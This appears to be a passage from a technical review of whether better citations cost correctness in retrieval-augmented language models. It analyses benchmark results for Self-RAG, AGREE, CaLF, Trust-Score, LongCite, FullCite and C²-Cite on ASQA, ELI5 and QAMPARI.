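| Natural Questions | Llama-2-13B | 45.8 / 42.8 | 47.9 / 50.5 | 51.0 / 62.0 |
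| Natural Questions | text-bison | 47.6 / 52.1 | 50.0 / 67.9 | 53.1 / 70.1 |
| StrategyQA | Llama-2-13B | 65.5 / 20.6 | 65.0 / 25.5 | 64.6 / 30.2 |
| StrategyQA | text-bison | 74.5 / 13.6 | 74.1 / 33.4 | 74.9 / 39.2 |
| ASQA | Llama-2-13B | 35.2 / 38.2 | 35.7 / 50.2 | 39.4 / 64.0 |
| ASQA | text-bison | 39.5 / 47.3 | 39.5 / 65.9 | 40.9 / 73.2 |
| QAMPARI | Llama-2-13B | 21.0 / 10.2 | 17.1 / 40.4 | 17.9 / 51.4 |
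| QAMPARI | text-bison | 20.3 / 22.7 | 20.1 / 60.1 | 20.9 / 62.9 |

With repeated search, citation recall rises in every row, and correctness falls in only two, both with Llama-2-13B. The drop on StrategyQA amounts to about four questions. The drop on QAMPARI, from 21.0 to 17.9, is the best-documented case of the trade-off in either system because one team measured both scores on the same base model. The loss is also more than three times the standard deviation of 0.9 that Gao and colleagues found for the few-shot baseline.

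But text-bison went through the same training and its recall-5 rose slightly, from 20.3 to 20.9, so the method does not always reduce the number of correct answers on list questions. The few-shot baseline also had an advantage, because its prompt contained worked examples of QAMPARI's list format. AGREE had no such examples, and its training prompt specified answers of three to five sentences. A weaker model may have been less able to switch to lists.

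On ASQA, AGREE with Llama-2-13B gained 4.2 points of correctness over the few-shot baseline, but 3.7 of those points came from repeated search, which gave the model more evidence than the baseline had. With a single search, correctness was almost unchanged (35.7 against 35.2), while citation recall rose by 12 points. Training for citations seems not to have reduced correctness on ASQA, but it added little to it.

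Ye and colleagues also varied the training data for Llama-2-13B. On QAMPARI with a single search, training on Natural Questions alone gave a recall-5 of 15.7 and a citation recall of 33.1. Training on all three datasets gave 17.1 and 40.4, and training on answers written by text-bison gave 17.9 and 52.5. All three versions were less correct than few-shot prompting, but among them, correctness rose with citation quality. The opposite order would be more likely if better citation quality itself reduced correctness.

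### How much depends on the baseline

Whether Self-RAG lost correct answers depends heavily on which baseline it is compared with. The table compares its score of 31.7 on ASQA with six baselines of the same size. The fifth is the only baseline that doesn't answer from retrieved passages.

| Baseline (13B) | Correctness | Citation F1 | Self-RAG's difference in correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat, few-shot | 35.2 | 38.9 | −3.5 |
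| Alpaca | 34.8 | 2.6 | −3.1 |
| Llama-2-Chat, no worked examples | 32.8 | 25.6 | −1.1 |
| Llama-2-Chat, another run with five passages | 32.6 | 55.8 | −0.9 |
| Llama-2, citations added afterwards | 25.0 | 23.6 | +6.7 |
| Llama 2 without chat or instruction training | 16.3 | 2.8 | +15.4 |

The first row is Gao and colleagues' result, which Li and colleagues used in their main comparison. The fourth is Li and colleagues' own run of the same chat model, from another part of their paper. The two runs differ by 2.6 points in correctness and 16.9 in citation F1, although both used five passages per question. Measured against Li and colleagues' own run, Self-RAG's loss in correctness on ASQA shrinks from 3.5 points to 0.9. On ELI5, their run scored 12.1 for correctness and 17.9 for citation F1. Against that baseline, Self-RAG's loss in correctness falls to 1.4 points and AGREE's to 2.7, while AGREE's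 gain in citation F1 falls to 0.5 points.

The choice of starting model is another problem. Asai and colleagues trained Self-RAG from the plain version of Llama 2, which scored only 16.3 on ASQA with retrieved passages. Self-RAG did much better than that model on both measures, but this comparison is too generous because the plain model had no instruction training, and any such training would have helped. Comparing Self-RAG with Llama-2-Chat is also unfair, because Meta trained the chat model extensively. AGREE doesn't have this problem, because Ye and colleagues started from the chat version.

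The fairest comparison for Self-RAG is in the original paper, at the smaller model size of 7 billion parameters. Asai and colleagues trained a second model on the same questions and answers, without the passages and reflection tokens, and gave it retrieved passages only at test time. It scored 31.0 on ASQA, and Self-RAG scored 30.0. Their citation F1 scores, calculated from the published precision and recall, were 6.0 and 67.3. Self-RAG's one-point loss on ASQA is small compared with its gain in citation quality, and may not be a real difference.

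Answer length can also change the result. When Asai and colleagues first ran Llama-2-Chat, it wrote nearly 100 tokens per answer, compared with about 40 for ChatGPT. This inflated its correctness score, because longer answers are more likely to include the reference strings. The researchers therefore limited the baselines to 100 tokens instead of ALCE's usual 300, which reduced average lengths to between 30 and 60. Without this limit, Self-RAG would have appeared to lose more correct answers. But length probably doesn't explain the higher few-shot score of 35.2, because those answers averaged only 38 words.

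Self-RAG was trained on this kind of question, with 3,897 examples from ASQA in its training data, while few-shot prompting relied on a couple of worked examples. One might therefore have expected Self-RAG to score higher on correctness.

### Choosing better-cited answers without training

Gao and colleagues ran a simpler experiment that avoids most of these problems with baselines. They sampled four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall. AGREE selects its training examples in much the same way, but in Gao's experiment the model and the passages stay the same.

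For ChatGPT on ASQA, citation recall rose from 73.6 to 84.8, while correctness barely changed, from 40.4 to 40.2. Gao and colleagues also tried the method on four open models and on the other two ALCE datasets. Citation recall rose in all fifteen combinations of model and dataset. Correctness fell in nine and rose in six, and never changed by more than two points. Preferring well-cited answers therefore doesn't by itself produce losses of three or four points, at least when choosing among four answers the model would have given anyway.

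The results were worst on ELI5, where correctness fell for four of the five models, but only by 0.2 to 1.0 points. Citation recall for those four rose by 13 to 18 points.

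## Why can better citations cost correct facts?

Li and colleagues suggested that the two kinds of hallucination might cause the trade-off, but they did not test this separately. An obvious problem with the explanation is that hallucinations tend to hurt both scores. For example, the false and unsupported sentence about Canada lowers citation F1 and takes up room that a correct host could have filled. If a better model writes a true and supported sentence instead, both scores rise.

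For the scores to move in opposite directions, something has to treat truth and support differently. The table shows what happens when a more cautious system deletes the third sentence of the World Cup answer and keeps the supported sentences on Mexico and Italy:

| Third sentence | Correctness before and after | Citation F1 before and after |
|---|---|---|
| True and supported | 3/4 → 2/4 | 1 → 1 |
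| True but unsupported | 3/4 → 2/4 | 2/3 → 1 |
| False but supported | 2/4 → 2/4 | 1 → 1 |
| False and unsupported | 2/4 → 2/4 | 2/3 → 1 |

Only deleting a true but unsupported sentence raises the citation score and lowers the correctness score, and the answer contains no falsehood before or after the deletion. The deleted sentence was an attribution hallucination by Li and colleagues' definitions, so that half of their explanation has some merit, but generation hallucination plays no part.

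### Facts from memory

True but unsupported sentences often come from parametric knowledge, so a model that remembers more can be more correct and still have worse citations.

Aly, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models*, saw such a trade-off between two OpenAI models from 2023. In Gao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 scored higher than ChatGPT on correctness (41.3 to 40.4 on ASQA and 14.2 to 12.0 on ELI5) but lower on citation F1 (71.9 to 73.1 on ASQA and 46.9 to 50.5 on ELI5). The ASQA differences are only about a point, though, and a later comparison did not show the same citation loss. In *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, Song, Sim and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 had better citations than GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT, on all three ALCE datasets.

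Song and colleagues also tried to measure the use of memory directly. They took questions that the retrieved passages could not answer and calculated the share of claims in each response that still matched the reference answer. On ASQA, GPT-4 scored 12.7 and GPT-3.5 scored 9.7. GPT-4 may have scored higher partly because it answered more questions (87% against 71%). The scores leave out cases where a model answers from memory and the passages happen to contain the same fact, so they probably understate how much the models rely on memory.

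### Counting only what the passages support

If facts from memory cause the trade-off, it should disappear when the correctness score ignores them. Aly and colleagues introduced a measure that does this, *passage-grounded correctness*. It gives credit for a reference fact only if the response contains the fact and the retrieved passages support it. Let $G$ be the set of facts in the reference answer, $D$ the facts that the passages support, and $R$ the facts in the response:

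$$\text{passage-grounded correctness} = \frac{|G \cap D \cap R|}{|G|}$$

The fact doesn't need a correct citation, because support from any of the retrieved passages will do.

Song and colleagues use the same numerator but a different denominator:

$$\text{share of available facts found} = \frac{|G \cap D \cap R|}{|G \cap D|}$$

A model can therefore get full marks even if the search missed part of the answer. They object that ordinary correctness limits a model that uses only the retrieved documents to $|G \cap D| / |G|$, while a model that answers from memory can score 1.

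In the World Cup example, the passages support two of the four hosts, Mexico and Italy:

| Version of the answer | Ordinary correctness | Passage-grounded correctness | Share of available facts found | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 3/4 | 2/4 | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| Without the sentence on the United States | 2/4 | 2/4 | 2/2 | 1 |
| With a fourth sentence naming France, uncited | 4/4 | 2/4 | 2/2 | 4/7 |
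| Mexico only | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

Deleting the sentence on the United States now raises citation F1 from 2/3 to 1 and leaves both grounded scores unchanged, so the trade-off disappears. The last row shows that excessive caution is still penalized, because leaving out Italy loses a fact that the passages support.

Aly and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their own results. They trained MistralOrca, an open 7-billion-parameter model, with a method called CaLF, which uses an entailment-style model to select well-cited training examples. On ELI5, citation F1 rose from 43.3 with few-shot prompting to 73.1 after training. Ordinary correctness fell from 20.8 to 18.4, but passage-grounded correctness went from 12.5 to 13.1. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, ordinary correctness fell from 17.7 to 17.0 and passage-grounded correctness rose from 10.8 to 11.9. MistralOrca's gain of 0.6 is about as large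 as the variation between runs, so it may not be a real improvement. Still, the losses were in facts the passages did not support, and there is no sign that either model lost supported facts.

A question is *answerable* if the passages support at least one reference fact. To score a whole dataset, Song and colleagues add up the share of available facts found for every answerable question the model answered. They divide this total by the number of questions the model answered and, separately, by the number of answerable questions, then take the harmonic mean of the two results.

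Suppose six of ten questions are answerable, and a model answers all ten and finds 80% of the available facts in each of the six. Its total is 4.8, which is 48% when divided by the ten questions it answered and 80% when divided by the six answerable ones. The answer score is the harmonic mean of the two, 60. If the model instead refuses the four unanswerable questions and one answerable one, and finds 80% of the facts in the other five, its total falls to 4, but the percentages become 80% and 67% and the score rises to 73. The model finds fewer facts but scores higher because it no longer answers questions for which it has no evidence.

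This answer score is one of three equal parts of *Trust-Score*:

$$\text{Trust-Score} = \tfrac{1}{3}(\text{answer score} + \text{citation F1} + \text{refusal score})$$

The refusal score is the average of two F1 scores, one for refusing the right questions and one for answering the right ones. *CAGE* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) still uses these measures, and reports all three parts for a system that works out which passages support which parts of an answer before writing it.

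### Should facts from memory count?

Someone who asks which countries hosted the World Cup would probably rather have three correct hosts than two. Passage-grounded scoring gives no credit for the third host if the retrieved passages don't support it. The trade-off therefore disappears partly because of how the scoring defines correctness, even though the user still loses a true fact.

Song and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that in many applications a model is expected to use its own knowledge, with retrieved documents as an aid. They study the stricter case, in which every claim must come from the documents. That standard is right for a tool that summarises a company's files or court records, but less obviously right for a general assistant.

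The opposing argument is that readers can't check what a model remembers. Aly and colleagues write that using memory gives up the transparency that citations are meant to provide, and that balancing the two is an unsolved problem. Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) take a middle course by defining a task in which a model must consider both external sources and its internal knowledge when generating citations.

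A simpler compromise for the World Cup answer is to keep the sentence on the United States and remove its citation. Correctness stays at 3/4. Citation recall stays at 2/3, because ALCE requires a source for every sentence, but precision rises to 1 and F1 to 4/5. The reader gets the fact and isn't misled about its source. A score that did not penalise honest uncited statements would rate this option even higher.

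Song and colleagues' data don't show that facts from memory are the main source of false statements. The team checked whether each wrong item in answers to QAMPARI's list questions appeared anywhere in the passages. For GPT-4, only 10.7% of wrong items were absent from the passages, compared with 27.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The check was a simple text match, so a model may still have produced a wrong name from memory when the passages mentioned it for an unrelated reason. Even so, a ban on memory might leave most of these errors in place, because many could come from misreading the passages.

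### Short answers and refusals

Some trade-offs remain even under passage-grounded scoring, because a system can raise its citation score by writing less. Suppose a model could write four true sentences, each naming one host, and the chances that its passages support them are 90%, 80%, 60% and 30%. If it writes only the first sentence, its expected citation F1 is 0.90 and its correctness is 1/4. With the same knowledge and honesty, it would score 0.85 and 2/4 by writing the first two sentences, or 0.65 and 4/4 by writing all four.

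Aly and colleagues removed the end-of-answer marker from the training data, so the model kept writing up to a limit of 256 tokens instead of stopping after about 71. On ASQA, correctness rose from 39.9 to 46.9 and passage-grounded correctness from 33.8 to 39.7, while citation recall fell from 84.1 to 71.1 and precision from 83.8 to 81.7. The longer answers contained more supported facts but also a larger share of unsupported sentences. The model's memory can't be the whole explanation, because the passage-grounded score counts only facts found in the passages.

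A refusal is the extreme case of writing less, and its effect on the citation score depends on the scoring rule. ALCE treats "I couldn't find an answer" as a sentence without a citation and gives it a citation recall of 0. Trust-Score leaves refusals out of its citation F1. When Song and colleagues told Llama-3-8B to refuse questions that the passages could not answer, it answered only 14 of ASQA's 948 questions, although 610 were answerable. Its citation F1 was 86.5, higher than GPT-4's, but its answer score was 3.0.

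Combining the scores does not fully solve the problem. This model answered almost no questions and had a Trust-Score of 39.4, while the same model with post-hoc citations answered 78% of the questions and scored 38.1. Most users would prefer the second system, despite its poor citations.

Training a model to refuse can also cost facts, but it doesn't have to. Song and colleagues trained two Llama models with and without examples of refusals and tested them on ASQA:

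| Model | Training | Questions answered | Answer score | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Without refusals | 100% | 51.8 | 77.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | With refusals | 65% | 52.5 | 83.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | Without refusals | 100% | 56.5 | 81.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | With refusals | 56% | 53.9 | 88.3 |

About 64% of the questions were answerable. Llama-2 answered roughly that share and improved on both measures. The trade-off appeared in Llama-3, which had become too cautious. It answered 535 questions, so it must have refused at least 75 answerable ones, and its answer score fell.

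### Missing and misleading passages

Weak retrieval makes caution more expensive, because a model that keeps to the passages has to leave out whatever the search missed.

Song and colleagues counted 610 of 948 ASQA questions as answerable from the top five passages, compared with 295 of 1,000 on QAMPARI and 207 of 1,000 on ELI5. For nearly four fifths of the ELI5 questions, the passages supported none of the three reference claims. This may help explain why Self-RAG and AGREE lost correctness most clearly on ELI5. The count probably understates the quality of retrieval, because it considers only those three claims.

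A human evaluation by Aly and colleagues shows the same method with good and bad retrieval. Judges rated answers from CaLF and from a model that had ordinary fine-tuning on four examples. They scored citations and also rated how informative each answer was, from 1 to 5:

| Dataset | Citation F1, ordinary fine-tuning | Citation F1, CaLF | Informativeness, ordinary fine-tuning | Informativeness, CaLF |
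|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 65.2 | 93.7 | 4.07 | 4.67 |
| Biographies | 84.3 | 97.3 | 4.60 | 4.87 |
| ELI5 | 68.7 | 82.7 | 4.13 | 3.30 |

CaLF improved on both measures for ASQA and the biographies, where the passages came from Wikipedia. On ELI5, its citations were better but its answers were less informative, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale. Aly and colleagues attribute this to weak BM25 search over a large and noisy collection of web pages. When the search returned passages of little use, CaLF still wrote accurately cited answers from them instead of drawing on its memory. The sample was small, at 30 answers per system on each dataset, and some of the judges had co-written the paper. But the drop is large, and the explanation fits the results on the other two datasets.

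Better passages should then raise correctness without much harm to citations. Li and colleagues tested this by giving their APO model five "oracle" passages, chosen because they contain the reference answers. On ASQA, correctness rose from 40.5 to 52.4, while citation F1 fell from 71.2 to 68.3. With Llama-2-13B-Chat on ELI5, correctness rose from 12.1 to 16.9 and citation F1 from 17.9 to 24.0. These figures are a best case, because a real search engine can't use the reference answers to choose passages. They still suggest that poor passages account for many of the missing facts.

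Wrong passages cause a different loss. If passage 3 names Canada as the 1994 host, a model that gives the right host from memory scores 3/4 on ordinary correctness, while one that repeats the error scores 2/4. Both score 2/4 on passage-grounded correctness, because no passage supports the right answer, so that metric can't detect this kind of loss.

### Training for support alone

Training can add to these problems if it rewards support but not usefulness. A single supported sentence on Mexico would then get the full reward, and so would a supported but irrelevant sentence on the length of a football match.

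Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *FineRef* that earlier researchers concentrated on whether a citation matches its sentence and neglected whether either is relevant to the question. They add that models trained only on accurately cited examples get little practice at ignoring useless passages, so in real use the models cite irrelevant ones.

The evidence that better citations reduce correctness is mixed. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on the good sentences from their preference data, citation F1 on ELI5 rose from 18.2 to 32.5 and correctness fell from 13.0 to 10.6. This would fit the idea that training a model to support its claims makes it give fewer correct facts. On ASQA, however, the same training lowered both scores, correctness from 36.6 to 29.0 and citation F1 from 63.5 to 61.4.

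Aly and colleagues tested the two parts of CaLF separately, on three models and two datasets. They first trained each model on a filtered set of its own answers. Citation recall and precision rose in all six cases, but passage-grounded correctness fell in three. The largest fall was from 28.3 to 24.1, for Mistral-Instruct on ASQA. Rewarding support alone can't explain these falls, because the filter also required the answers to contain the expected facts.

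They then added a second part, which gives more weight in training to the words that decide whether a passage supports a sentence, such as names. Although this increased the emphasis on support, passage-grounded correctness ended above its starting level in all six cases. Mistral-Instruct reached 29.6 on ASQA, with better citations than before. So training can emphasize support more without losing correct facts, at least if another part of the training checks that the facts are there.

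### The Pareto frontier

Whether a system has to give up correct facts for better citations also depends on how good it already is. Economists call a choice *Pareto-optimal* if no available alternative is better in one respect without being worse in another, and they call the set of all such choices the *Pareto frontier*. A system below the frontier can improve both correctness and citation quality, but a system on it can improve one only by giving up some of the other.

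The frontier that researchers can observe consists of the best systems so far. These are published results on ASQA. Blueprint is a 3-billion-parameter system for writing cited answers, and the last two rows use the same MistralOrca model:

| System | Correctness | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RAG, 7B | 30.0 | 67.3 |
| Blueprint, 3B | 33.8 | 77.8 |
| ChatGPT | 40.4 | 73.1 |
| AGREE on text-bison | 40.9 | 75.1 |
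| GPT-4 | 41.3 | 71.9 |
| CaLF, 7B | 41.7 | 81.5 |
| FineRef, 7B | 43.1 | 84.9 |

Among the first five systems, Blueprint, AGREE and GPT-4 form the frontier. In that order, each is more correct than the one before but has worse citations, so anyone comparing only these three would see a trade-off. But CaLF then beat all three on both measures with a much smaller model than GPT-4, and FineRef beat CaLF, so the old frontier showed only what those earlier systems could do. CaLF's lead over GPT-4 of almost ten points in citation F1 is larger than the variation between CaLF's training runs, but its lead in correctness is not.

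The retrieved passages limit how many correct facts a fully supported answer can contain, and training cannot remove that limit. Aly and colleagues provide a rough estimate of it for their three passages per question. They submitted the complete passages as the answer, which gave a passage-grounded correctness of 49.5 and citation scores above 98. CaLF scored 33.8 on correctness in the same comparison, so it left out almost a third of the supported facts. A better model could add those facts with good citations. It would have to add facts from memory, and so lower its citation quality, only as its correctness approached 49.5.

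The copied passages also beat every system in the table on both measures, with an ordinary correctness of 50.6. But they ran to more than 500 tokens and scored 11.8 on MAUVE, against CaLF's 80.1, so readers would be unlikely to want them as answers. A trade-off between correctness and citation quality therefore makes sense only if answers must also be reasonably short and readable.

Aksitov, Chang and colleagues (2023) drew a related distinction in an early Google study, *Characterizing Attribution and Fluency Tradeoffs for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*. In a *global* trade-off, a better model or better input improves two measures together, which moves the system to a higher frontier curve. In a *local* trade-off, some fixed constraint forces a choice between the measures, so a change moves the system along the same curve.

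They tested three sizes of Google's PaLM model (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters) on 100 conversations, each ending with a question. An entailment model checked whether the replies followed from the evidence, and PaLM itself scored fluency, based on whether each reply made sense in the conversation. With the right evidence in the prompt, larger models did better on the two measures combined. So did models that always picked the most probable next word instead of sampling.

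Using several retrieved passages instead of only the top one improved attribution, because the right passage was more likely to be among them, but it could reduce fluency. Aksitov and colleagues studied this by limiting the space in the prompt, so that extra evidence pushed out earlier parts of the conversation. The replies then fitted the evidence better but the conversation worse. This trade-off is specific to prompts with limited space, and it should weaken if there is room for both.

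They also found that the smallest model could match the largest if it wrote seven replies and a program picked the best. But they used the same automatic measures to pick the replies and to score them, so some of the gain was guaranteed.

Fluency is not correctness, since a reply can make perfect sense and be false. Song and colleagues provide a more direct test of scale with four sizes of the Qwen-2.5 model. They used few-shot prompts on ASQA, with an instruction to refuse if the passages lacked the answer:

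| Model | Questions answered | Answer score | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 30% | 21.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 99% | 50.6 | 6.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 27% | 37.7 | 51.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 92% | 58.9 | 75.5 |

Both scores rose steeply from the smallest model to the largest, as they also did on QAMPARI and ELI5. The 3-billion-parameter model refused almost three quarters of the questions, so its results are weak evidence of a trade-off, even though its citation F1 was 45 points higher than the 1.5-billion-parameter model's and its answer score was 13 points lower. The 7-billion-parameter model answered most of the questions and did better on both measures.

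## Does writing citations along with the answer make it worse?

Memory, caution and weak retrieval all affect which facts a model puts in its answer. Citing might also make the answer worse, even when the passages contain everything the model needs, because in one-pass citation the model has to decide where to put each marker and which number to give it while writing the text. If so, asking for citations should lower correctness, and moving them to a later step should restore it.

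### With and without the demand for citations

The simplest test is to give a model the same passages and change only the instruction. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) did this on ELI5 with two open 7-billion-parameter models, Zephyr and Llama 2. It used ALCE's instruction as the citation prompt and the same instruction without the citation rules as the standard prompt.

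Answers to the standard prompt have no citations to score, so the researchers used their own tool, MIRAGE, to add citations to both sets of answers. MIRAGE finds the words that depended on the passages by comparing the model's word probabilities with and without those passages. It then traces each of those words to the passage text that influenced it most.

| Model | Prompt | Correctness | Citation F1 (MIRAGE's citations) |
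|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | Standard | 11.3 | 34.1 |
| Zephyr | Citation | 9.9 | 45.6 |
| Llama 2 | Standard | 13.0 | 20.6 |
| Llama 2 | Citation | 11.8 | 27.6 |

Requiring citations lowered Zephyr's correctness by 12% and Llama 2's by 9%. Qi and colleagues take this as a sign of a trade-off between answer quality and citation quality.

But the citation scores suggest that something other than the markers lowered correctness. MIRAGE attached the citations in all four rows, and the passages it cited still supported the answers to the citation prompt better. The instruction must have changed the text itself, probably by keeping the models closer to the passages. On ELI5, where the passages often lack the reference claims, that alone could lower correctness. The models also often ignored the instruction, leaving most of their sentences without a marker (54.5% for Zephyr and 62.4% for Llama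 2). Passage-grounded correctness would help separate the two explanations, because it should fall only if the models also lost facts that the passages support.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *LongCite*, ran a similar comparison on questions about long documents, where the answer is normally in the text. Seven models answered each question twice, once in the ordinary way and once with citations to numbered sentences. GPT-4o then rated the answers against a reference, with the citations removed. The researchers also trained two small models on 44,600 cited answers, and trained the same models on those answers without the citations. The last two rows compare these versions:

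| Model | Correctness without citations | Correctness with citations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 78.3 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 69.4 |
| GLM-4 | 77.2 | 73.7 |
| Mistral Large | 76.4 | 73.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | 70.8 | 62.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 65.5 | 62.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.2 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after training | 67.6 | 71.7 |
| GLM-4-9B after training | 65.6 | 70.4 |

All seven untrained models did worse with citations, although Claude lost less than a point. Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to the models' earlier training, which had not prepared them to write in this format. The trained models fit that explanation, since they did better with citations than without. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025) reran the trained Llama model in *SelfCite*, and it scored 69.6. This score halves the model's gain from citations, but it still did better with them than without.

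In the comparison of untrained models, the citation prompt also included a worked example and put a number before every sentence of the document, so the demand for citations may not explain the whole effect. The effect also varied widely by task. GPT-4o fell from 61.3 to 46.0 on summaries of government reports but only from 83.3 to 81.0 on a Chinese search dataset. Claude's score on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, rose from 75.3 to 81.3.

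### When citing seems to help

A newer experiment found gains without any training. In *FullCite*, a system from Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, the model follows each claim with the name of a document and a word-for-word quotation from it. The researchers tested two open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, with three ways of getting the quotations right:

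- **Prompt only:** the model receives instructions and nothing enforces them.
- **Repaired:** if a quotation is slightly wrong, a program replaces it with the most similar text in the document. The researchers call this "posthoc", but the model still writes its quotations along with the answer.
- **Constrained:** as the model writes, a program blocks any word that would break the format or misquote the document.

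The table gives correctness for eight of the nine combinations of dataset and question type. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and ExpertQA contains questions from 32 fields. For yes-or-no questions, the table reports the F1 score averaged over the two answers. For the others, it reports ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording an answer shares with the reference answer in the same order.

| Questions | No citations | Prompt only | Repaired | Constrained |
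|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, facts | 12.5 | 26.7 | 15.3 | 12.5 |
| BioASQ, yes or no | 38.6 | 81.8 | 69.5 | 63.9 |
| BioASQ, facts | 36.7 | 42.2 | 52.6 | 52.3 |
| BioASQ, lists | 30.7 | 41.8 | 48.1 | 46.2 |
| BioASQ, summaries | 27.0 | 38.7 | 42.3 | 39.9 |
| ExpertQA, yes or no | 49.0 | 60.7 | 48.4 | 38.5 |
| ExpertQA, lists | 17.3 | 17.7 | 20.2 | 19.7 |
| ExpertQA, summaries | 17.5 | 17.6 | 17.3 | 16.6 |

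The prompt that asked for citations scored higher than the one that didn't in every row, sometimes by a wide margin, but the citations probably don't explain all of the gain. Yeginbergen and colleagues point out that on yes-or-no questions, the models often ignored the instruction and cited nothing. The jump from 38.6 to 81.8 on those questions must therefore have come largely from some other difference. The 38.6 is also suspiciously low, since random guessing would normally score between 40 and 50. On the other questions, ROUGE-L measures shared wording, so an answer that stays close to its source may score higher without containing more correct facts.

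The documents were also unusually good, because annotators had already matched them to the questions and the researchers had discarded about 850 examples in which the evidence was not explicit. Keeping a model to such documents is unlikely to make its answers much less correct.

Strictly enforcing the citation format does seem to make answers less correct. The constrained version scored lower than the repaired version in all eight rows, though often by only a point or two. On ASQA, both versions scored far below the prompt-only version, but their citations were much better. Qwen's F1 score for citing the correct documents rose from 33.9 with the prompt alone to 81.0 with repair. Much of the lost correctness probably came from refusals. If a model failed to produce a valid citation after several attempts, the system replied that it could not answer, which happened about 40% of the time on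 ASQA.

### Do the markers disturb the text?

In *C2-Cite*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) suggest that citation markers make answers worse by interrupting the patterns of text that a model learned in its original training. They fine-tuned a model on SynSciQA++, a set of cited answers, and separately on the same answers with the markers removed. The version trained with markers gave less correct answers. A marker such as [2] has almost no meaning of its own, since it refers to a different document in every prompt, yet the model has to attend to it while writing the next sentence.

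Their method, C²-Cite, gives the marker a meaning. A language model represents every token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. C²-Cite turns each marker into a single token and replaces its usual embedding with the average of the embeddings of all $N$ tokens in the document it refers to:

$$\mathbf{c}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{e}^{(i)}_j$$

In the World Cup example, the marker for passage 1 would be an average of the tokens about Mexico's tournament, and the marker for passage 2 would be an average of the tokens about Italy's.

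A small classifier, the *citation router*, then decides at each step whether the next token should be an ordinary word or a marker. If it chooses a marker, the model converts its current internal state into a vector $\mathbf{z}$ and compares it with the embeddings of all the documents:

$$\mathbf{p} = \text{softmax}(\mathbf{C}\,\mathbf{z})$$

Here $\mathbf{C}$ contains one document embedding per row, and $\mathbf{p}$ gives the probability of each marker. After "Mexico hosted the 1986 World Cup", the state should be closest to the embedding of passage 1. The model therefore picks a source by its content and doesn't have to recall a number.

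The last component concerns the text after a marker. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. C²-Cite adds a penalty during training, the *attention loss*, if later words give the earlier markers more or less attention than a target amount. The target is higher for words close to the marker. Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

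$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{marker choice}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{router}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}}$$

The results below are all for Llama-3-8B, with citation F1 first and correctness second. FRONT is the training method from *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models*. The last two rows show C²-Cite with one component removed.

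| System | ASQA | ELI5 | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt asking for citations | 57.9 / 38.6 | 34.3 / 9.2 | 14.3 / 18.6 |
| FRONT | 72.0 / 42.8 | 51.2 / 9.8 | 27.6 / 9.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on SynSciQA++ | 47.1 / 41.2 | 25.8 / 9.0 | 25.6 / 16.0 |
| C²-Cite on SynSciQA++ | 75.3 / 48.8 | 54.8 / 10.7 | 29.6 / 13.8 |
| C²-Cite with ordinary marker embeddings | 48.8 / 40.9 | 38.5 / 9.6 | 26.1 / 8.5 |
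| C²-Cite without the attention loss | 70.4 / 46.3 | 50.8 / 10.3 | 18.6 / 12.9 |

C²-Cite beats FRONT on both citation F1 and correctness on all three datasets. On ASQA, it scores 3.3 points higher on citation F1 and 6.0 points higher on correctness. Yu and colleagues report that it improves correctness over FRONT by 17.4% on average.

That average leaves out the trade-off on QAMPARI's list questions, where C²-Cite's correctness is well above FRONT's but 4.8 points below the plain prompt's. FRONT had lost almost half of the plain prompt's correct answers, so it was easy to beat. The plain prompt also asks for citations, so the presence of markers alone can't explain C²-Cite's lower correctness. Although C²-Cite was designed to stop markers from harming the answer, it gains 4.0 points of citation F1 and loses 2.2 points of correctness compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

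The last two rows show that both components are useful, but they don't test the hypothesis about disturbed patterns, because every version in the table writes markers. The document embeddings may raise correctness by preventing a disturbance, or by giving the model the source's content again at a useful moment. On QAMPARI, C²-Cite with ordinary embeddings is also much less correct than ordinary fine-tuning (8.5 against 16.0), even though both use ordinary markers. The other parts of the method evidently work badly without the document embeddings, so the drop in correctness from removing them is weak evidence of how much markers harm a normal system.

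A better test would replace the citation markers with meaningless symbols. If correctness fell by the same amount, the interruption would be the likely cause. If it didn't, the cause would more likely be having to choose a source. The comparison of training with and without markers comes closest to such a test, but it shows only that correctness fell, not why. Zhang and colleagues made the same comparison with different data and saw correctness rise, so markers don't always reduce it.

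### How much text a citation points to

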